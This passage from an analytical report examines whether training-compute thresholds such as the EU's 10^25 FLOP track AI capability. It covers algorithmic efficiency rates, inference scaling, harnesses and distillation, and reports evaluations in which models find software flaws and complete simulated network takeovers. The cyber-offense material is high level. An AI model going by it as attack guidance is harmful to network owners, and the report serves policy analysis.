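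150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12×10^14) ≈ 1.7×10^23 FLOP

or a sixtieth of 10^25. Chips in a large training run seldom average much more than half their full speed, so the true figure is probably below 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's guidelines start to treat image generators as general-purpose models.

Someone who wants fake pictures of a particular person doesn't have to repeat that run, because they can adapt a downloaded model on an ordinary gaming computer. A full day of computing on the graphics card that trained Swift is at most 3×10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of 10^25, and adapting an image model usually takes much less. As with the MegaSyn software, a threshold for new training runs comes too late. Laws can still apply to the people who make or share the images and to the websites that offer to make them.

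Face recognition takes less compute than generating images. A typical system turns each photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, in such a way that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Suppose the network does 25 billion operations per photograph, and its developer trains it on 6 million photographs, going through them 20 times. Training costs about three times as much as just running the network, so the total is

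3 × (25×10^9) × (6×10^6) × 20 = 9×10^18 FLOP

These assumptions are typical of openly available research systems, and the result is about a millionth of 10^25. To identify strangers in a crowd, the operator also needs cameras and a large collection of photographs labelled with names. A government with a national register of identity photographs already has such a collection, and a compute threshold wouldn't affect its use.

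### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

Stanislav Fort replied within days, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. Fort works at AISLE, whose own system for finding flaws can use models from any developer, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He gave eight models the piece of FreeBSD code that contains the flaw, with a short explanation of what the code does. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

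Model size was a poor predictor of which model would succeed at which task. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. DeepSeek R1 uses seven times as many parameters per token but missed an essential part of the flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD code, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. GPT-OSS-120b also failed an exercise that Fort considers trivial for a junior analyst.

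OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens it trained these two models on. If it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-8B, the main training runs took about 8×10^23 and 1.1×10^24 FLOP, or a thirteenth and a ninth of 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning after the main run would add to both totals. Although these models are small to run, training them takes far more compute than an individual could afford.

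Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by picking out the right code. A reader quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people often cited the results as if they showed that a cheap model could find the same flaws when simply asked to search a large program. Fort had said that his tests didn't show this.

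False alarms were a serious weakness. Another reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then gave both the flawed and repaired versions to six models, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the sound functions would produce more than 6,600 false alarms alongside the ten real flaws. Ordinary functions would probably set off fewer false alarms than freshly repaired ones, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500.

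AISLE has since answered part of the criticism. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple program that feeds code to a small model piece by piece, so nobody has to tell the model where to look. The company reports that this program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using a model with 3.6 billion active parameters, and that FreeBSD's maintainers have also confirmed new bugs. The confirmed bugs are better evidence because people outside the company checked them.

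After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to exploit it. Mythos had also written a working attack on FreeBSD. When Fort asked the other models how to get around the main obstacle to such an attack, none came up with Mythos's solution. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not run.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs a test much closer to a complete attack. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a company's network, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,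 averaged 16.

In a later round, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. The newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, so success in the current simulations doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

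Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but both models are very probably above the EU threshold. For two older frontier models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, Hackenburg's group used estimates of 2.1×10^26 and 4.6×10^26 FLOP, or 21 and 46 times the threshold.

A model that is good at single steps can still fail at the whole attack, just as a model that gets most tokens right may rarely get a long answer entirely right. If one failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each of the 32 steps right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of the time. At 96% it finishes 27% of the time, and at 98% just over half. In real attempts, a model can often retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others. Still, a modest gain in reliability can separate a model that almost never finishes from one that often does. Fort's tests involved one judgement about one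 piece of code, so a model could do well on them and still fail on AISI's network.

### Which tasks need a frontier model?

The table sets the estimates beside the EU's threshold.

| Use | System | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing a drone | Swift's flight network | At most 1.1×10^17 | 1/90,000,000 | Time on one graphics card |
| Recognising faces | Typical research system | About 9×10^18 | 1/1,000,000 | Assumed network and data |
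| Writing a political message | Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7×10^23 | 1/60 | Parameters and tokens |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion | At most 1.7×10^23 | 1/60 | Hours of chip time |
| Arguing about politics | Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o choosing its replies | 7.5×10^23 for Llama alone | 1/13 | Parameters and tokens |
| Spotting a flaw in selected code | GPT-OSS-20b | About 8×10^23 | 1/13 | Parameters and assumed tokens |
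| Taking over a simulated network | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Not published | Probably above | Estimates for older frontier models |

Training takes the least compute for narrow skills with plentiful data or a clear score. Swift had a simulator that scored every move, and developers of face recognition have millions of labelled photographs. Taking over a network requires a sequence of many different skills, and as of May 2026 AISI had reported success only with frontier models. Open-weight models tend to catch up after a lag, so they may later succeed too.

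Persuasion doesn't fit this pattern well. The conversations covered hundreds of issues, and the only way to score a reply was to ask people whether they had changed their minds. Small models are still persuasive, probably because a political argument can succeed despite mistakes. An attacker who gets one detail of a computer system wrong may achieve nothing, whereas a false statistic in a conversation often goes unnoticed. How much errors reduce the chance of success may therefore matter as much as how narrow the task is.

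The OpenBSD flaw is an exception of the opposite kind. The task is very narrow because the flaw sits in one short stretch of code, but seven of the eight models failed to explain it fully. Finding the flaw takes several exact reasoning steps, and a model that gets one wrong may label the code safe.

AISLE's scanning program suggests that cutting a long task into short ones can remove the need for a frontier model. This suits the search for software flaws because a program can give a small model one piece of code at a time, and the model can examine each piece without remembering the others. An attack on a network is harder to divide up, since the attacker's next step depends on what the last one revealed. Someone would have to write software that tracks the whole attack and gives the small model one manageable task at a time. That takes expertise that a skilled criminal group may have but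 a novice doesn't.

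## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability each year, by a factor of 2 to 60 according to most estimates. A compute threshold could stay useful for several years at the low end of that range, but for only a few months at the high end.

Let g be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. A capability that takes C operations today takes C/g operations after one year and

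C / g^t

after t years. It falls below a threshold T when C/g^t equals T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. Suppose a capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is the EU's 10^25. Then C/T is 10, and its logarithm is 2.303. If efficiency triples every year, ln(g) is 1.099 and the capability drops below the threshold after 2.1 years. At g = 6 it takes 1.3 years, at g = 16 about 0.8 years, and at g = 60 less than 0.6 years, or just under seven months.

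An error in C matters little compared with an error in g. If the first run took twice as much compute as outsiders believed, the compute needed for the capability falls below the threshold one halving time later than they expect, which is about eight months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60. Researchers disagree about g by more than a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that g is constant over time and equal for large and small models, and both assumptions may be wrong.

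### Estimates from older models

The first measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. An old method can reach an easy level with a little more compute but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so the new method appears to save much more when the level is hard.

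For language models, the standard figure is a threefold gain a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula, dropped the floor because their data couldn't determine it, and let both remaining terms shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

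Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q measure how fast methods improve. A positive p means a network of a given size performs like a larger one from an earlier year, and a positive q means a given amount of training data has the effect that a larger amount had in an earlier year. Combining the two, the team found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

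At about that rate, efficiency would have grown some 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The team saw no gain even half that large between actual models in its data. It also warned that the result isn't compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

Another weakness is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be much slower or faster than estimated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval for the rate is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold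 a year.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Loss on old collections of text also misses much of what developers have worked on since 2023. Benchmarks cover more recent skills, but most become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability a and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and fits

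score = σ(s × (a − d))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year.

The team then related ability to training compute:

a = k × ln(C) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb/k). The average k was 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is about 6.

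Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k changes the estimate of g a lot. Llama 2 alone, where k is 0.20, gives an estimate of 4. Llama 3.1 alone, where k is 0.12, gives 20, and the team could not explain why that family differs. Together, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50, and if g were 1, the capability would never cross the threshold. When the team tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

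Judging by these numbers, efficiency and compute seem to contribute about equally to progress at the frontier. Better methods account for 0.30 of the yearly rise of 0.55. The other 0.25 is what a 4.5-fold increase in compute would add, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of four- to fivefold a year in the compute of frontier models. The 2024 study had attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to compute.

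### Catching up is faster than breaking new ground

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, which is how much improved methods raise the best achievable performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the work, is a nonprofit whose staff have proposed an international cap on training compute.

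The compute needed for a given capability should usually fall faster for developers who are catching up than for those at the frontier. The first developer may have used far more compute than it needed. Later developers know that the result is possible, may have read how it was done, and can train on the first model's outputs. Because distilled models rely on such outputs, there is good reason to exclude them from a study of the frontier, as Ho's team tried to do in 2025, but not from a study of catch-up. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for the formula above, which starts from a capability that somebody has already achieved.

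Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year. With more weight on the levels Scher considered more reliable, the average decline was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

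The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, though. The steepest is for a score of 45, which Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. AI training didn't become ten times more efficient in that week; either Anthropic had better methods than xAI, the company behind Grok, or the compute estimates were wrong.

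A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Scher posted the full analysis, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for most of the result. When Scher reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer developers may have tuned their models to these particular benchmarks, and the index favours tasks, such as using software tools, that nobody trained for in 2023. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them.

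A comparison of two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with about a tenth of the compute, and it outperformed the older model when allowed to reason. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about fortyfold a year. But the two models were about equally capable before the final training that taught them to follow instructions and reason, and the newer one costs more to run because it generates much more text.

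Scher's best guess is that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. In September 2025, the least compute any model had used to score 65 was 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher expected that figure to fall to 1.9×10^23 within a year, and the critic expected a similar drop, 13-fold, to 3×10^23. Scher also expected the benchmarks in the index to change, which would make both forecasts hard to check.

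The table converts the main ranges into the time a capability takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central rate per year | Range | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 0.6 to never |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
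| Epoch AI | Author's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 0.6 to 3.3 |
| Scher | Author's best guess for catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.4 to 3.3 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, the next two show how much the estimate varies between model families, and the last two are personal 80% intervals. The estimates aren't independent, since they draw on many of the same models and compute figures.

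Other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate from the study *Price of Progress*. The threefold estimate is based on the price of running models, not the compute used to train them, so its agreement with the other rates is only limited support for them.

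To keep a threshold at the same capability, a regulator would have to divide it by g every year. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.1×10^24 if g were 3, and to 4×10^22 if g were 16. The второй figure is an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Models just above it may prove harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers who can't easily afford to comply. They consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and the table supports their view.

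### Savings that appear only at large scale

All the estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, as the Baidu experiments suggested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an important exception.

Researchers trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade to measure how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a design that was standard before the transformer. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold estimate.

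The transformer accounts for much of the difference, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/C^0.075 with an old design and as 1/C^0.1 with a new one. The saving from switching then grows as C^0.25, so it is ten times larger when the old design would need 10,000 times the compute. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

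This extrapolation is bold, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The total also leaves more unexplained than the team reports. The team compares its total of 3,360 with the earlier estimate of 22,000 and finds a 6.5-fold gap, but the earlier figure covers nine years and the new one eleven. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be over 90,000-fold, and the gap would be nearly 30-fold.

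Better data could fill part of the gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the changes in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with the changes in public training data between 2019 and 2025. The result suggests that most progress in those years came from collecting and filtering text, but the experiment was small, so it would underestimate any design that helps only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

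If much of the historical gain came from the transformer, past rates can't simply go into the formula as g. A developer trying to match today's models with a tenth of the compute gains nothing by switching to a transformer, because today's leaders already use one. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Future savings have to come from improvements that nobody has made yet, or that have not yet spread to every developer.

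This casts more doubt on extrapolating the 2024 estimate than on extrapolating Scher's, which compares recent models that nearly all use transformers. It also implies that small developers have gained much less than the headline rates would imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods cut the compute needed by only about a factor of 20, less than the gain from faster chips.

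### How long others take to catch up

Researchers can also measure how many months other developers take to match the frontier, which doesn't require estimating compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall on its capabilities index. It also found that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. Both lags are based on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models tuned to those benchmarks.

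Scher's data contains an extreme example. Llama 3.1 405B was the first model in it to score 25, in July 2024. A year later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 reached the same level with 1.2 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 2.4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. It also scores above the original GPT-4, which got 21.5, though it is hard to believe that it is more capable. The critic of Scher's method admitted to having "no idea" what explained the result.

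Someone with a gaming card may be able to run a model that they could not have trained on it. Alibaba used about 1.7×10^24 FLOP to train Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on such a card. The same training would take about 1,500 years at full speed on the RTX 3090 from the drone experiments. The consumer-hardware lag therefore depends on some well-funded developer continuing to publish its models' parameters. If none did, people with one graphics card would have to wait until they could train such a model on it. The compute needed would take nearly seven years at g = 3, or about two at g = 60, to fall from 1.7×10^24 FLOP to the roughly 10^21 FLOP that the card can do in a year.

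### Do the leaders stay ahead?

Greater efficiency helps the largest developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone gets more performance from the same budget. In the paper's example, the developer with the most compute is the first to reach a dangerous capability. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, once methods have improved further, but by then the first developer has something more capable.

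How long a small developer takes to reach the leader's present level of effective compute depends on the gap between their budgets and on how fast efficiency and the small developer's budget grow. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year, everyone's budget grows 4.5-fold a year, and the small developer always spends a hundredth as much as the leader. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 6 × 4.5 = 27 a year, so it reaches the leader's present level after ln(100)/ln(27), or about 1.4 years. If its budget never grows, it needs ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. Faster efficiency growth shortens the delay but doesn't change the order in which developers reach a given level.

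For general models, regulators have a reason to watch the largest training runs, since new capabilities should appear there first. This argument holds only if good methods spread and the leading developers are working on the capability in question. It fails for specialised tools. For example, the team behind the racing drone Swift used very little compute, yet no frontier developer had already built a faster autonomous pilot.

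*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) is more hopeful for small developers. It argues that the returns to scale diminish so much that models built on limited budgets will come to perform almost as well as the best. Scaling laws for loss make this plausible. With a compute exponent of 0.178, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has 2.3 times the leader's reducible loss. If the leader's reducible loss is 0.16, like Chinchilla's, the smaller developer's is 0.36, a gap of 0.20. Once both have a thousand times more effective compute, the losses fall to 0.05 and 0.11, a gap of 0.06.

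Even if developers' losses converge, their models' abilities may not, because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in skill. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a hundredfold difference in compute always corresponds to 0.168 × ln(100) = 0.77 units, however advanced both developers are. That is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark data therefore gives no sign of convergence so far. But individual tasks do have ceilings. A perfect Connect Four player can't improve, and small models already write short political messages about as persuasively as frontier models.

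The risk of misuse depends more on what a model can do than on how far it trails the leading model. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model that can do it, even if better ones exist. The gap does matter to defenders, who can use the leading model before attackers have one as capable. A head start like the one Anthropic's partners got with Mythos Preview helps less against a new pathogen than against a cyberattack, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.

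## How much capability comes from compute that thresholds do not count well?

A model can become more capable after its main training run ends. Users can let it work longer on each problem or connect it to tools, and developers can improve it a great deal with a short round of additional training. A small model can also learn from a large one without repeating the large one's training. Compute thresholds count only some of the operations involved, and even those may add far more capability than the same number would in the main training run.

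### Exchanging training for thinking time

The cleanest measurement of this trade-off comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones could then vary the compute used in play, without retraining the networks, by changing how many positions AlphaZero searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

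On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in the compute used during play. Equivalently, a tenfold increase in compute during play was worth about a sevenfold increase in training compute. But each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so a larger search eventually stopped helping.

Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute during play than during training, and suggests a reason the amounts are so close. A search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. The exchange rate therefore applies to each move, and the total compute depends on how many moves the network plays.

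In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with both more post-training and more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on advanced science questions and competition mathematics, without much more training compute.

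Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worked out what this could mean for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which pre-training means the first large training run:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal compute for each answer, the extra compute is equivalent under the rule to 2.8 more orders of magnitude of training compute (4 × 0.7). The model should then perform like one trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The 0.7 is very uncertain, because the studies behind it, including Jones's, suggest values from 0.5 to 1. In this example, those values give an equivalent training compute of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

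Extra inference takes little compute if only a few questions need it. Ord gives rough figures for a GPT-4-level model: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training it takes 6×10^25 FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a normal answer takes 2×10^15 FLOP, so the model could give 30 billion answers before inference used as much compute as training. Using 100,000 times as much compute on one important question would take 2×10^20 FLOP, roughly a week's work for a single A100 chip.

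Ord concludes that inference scaling threatens to break governance by training-compute thresholds. He sees the main obstacle to such scaling as the fact that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and getting past that point takes substantial research. But developers were making fast progress on this. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains from inference scaling are largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think.

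Using more inference compute per answer also limits how widely a developer can offer a model. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A small model that uses a lot of inference compute may therefore match a larger one on a few hard problems without having the same effect on the world.

### The same model with two scores

A result from September 2026 shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a task and manage what it remembers.

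The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for six levels of reasoning effort:

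| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

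Astra's training compute is the same in all twelve results, so it doesn't explain the gap between the harnesses. Extra inference doesn't explain it either, because the higher-scoring runs were cheaper. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, probably because Astra could build on its earlier reasoning instead of reconstructing it from notes.

Within the Standard harness, the cheapest run also scored best, and low effort scored worse than no effort. So a rule that counted every operation a model used on a task would have predicted these scores badly too.

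TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The gap between harnesses may be much smaller on short tasks, where a model has little to remember. But a regulator who tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have seriously underestimated what it could do in these games.

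### Small additions after the main run

Researchers were measuring gains like these before reasoning models appeared. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed them as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C operations performs as well, once improved, as an unimproved model trained with C′ operations. The gain is then

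C′ / C

The team estimated the gains from published results rather than its own experiments, and often could give only a lower limit. Most of the methods it reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning these methods needed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. In another method, a second model rated 100 candidate answers and submitted the one it rated highest. This improved results on a mathematics test as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

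A method that produces a large gain on one test may produce little or none on another. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. The gain at following instructions is probably so high because more pre-training does little to improve that ability, so even a moderate improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The 2023 estimates are also out of date. Developers now build instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so those models' abilities cannot simply be multiplied by the old gains.

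Since then, post-training has become much larger. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts difficult problems and gets feedback on its solutions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most developers had previously spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. By its rough estimate, the new methods let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. A developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could then get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

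Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments. The compute comparison rests on outside estimates, but if it is right, ranking the two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order.

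A threshold on total training compute counts reinforcement learning, but for a while each operation of reinforcement learning added much more capability than an operation of pre-training. This advantage should shrink as post-training grows. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning phases at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with more than 10^26 for the largest complete training runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in eight months and become a large part of the total.

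Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start rising again, and GPT-6 to need more than GPT-4.5. But Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. He expects such increases to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning at the time of use as the main source of further gains from this method. Thresholds on training compute will miss a growing share of what determines a model's ability if Ord is right, but may regain some of their accuracy if Epoch AI is right.

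### What a small model inherits

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest version, the teacher writes explanations or solutions, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The student can also learn to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities are called soft labels, and they contain more information than the single token the teacher outputs.

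Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improved its results on a range of tests as much as about ten times the training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% of the small model's original training compute and did not increase the compute needed to run it. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues give an example from a test of school mathematics on which models had once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% right. Fine-tuning on high-quality model-generated data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

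These small models seem to inherit a narrow skill more easily than general ability. Erben and colleagues note that the small models are less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and cite research suggesting that reasoning improves on a broader range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters.

How much compute a distilled model took depends on where the count starts. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them:

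| What the count includes | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8×10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8×10^22 |
| Also writing the text | 2 × (405×10^9) × 10^12, added to the first row | 8.6×10^23 |
| Also training the teacher | 3.8×10^25, added to the second row | 3.9×10^25 |

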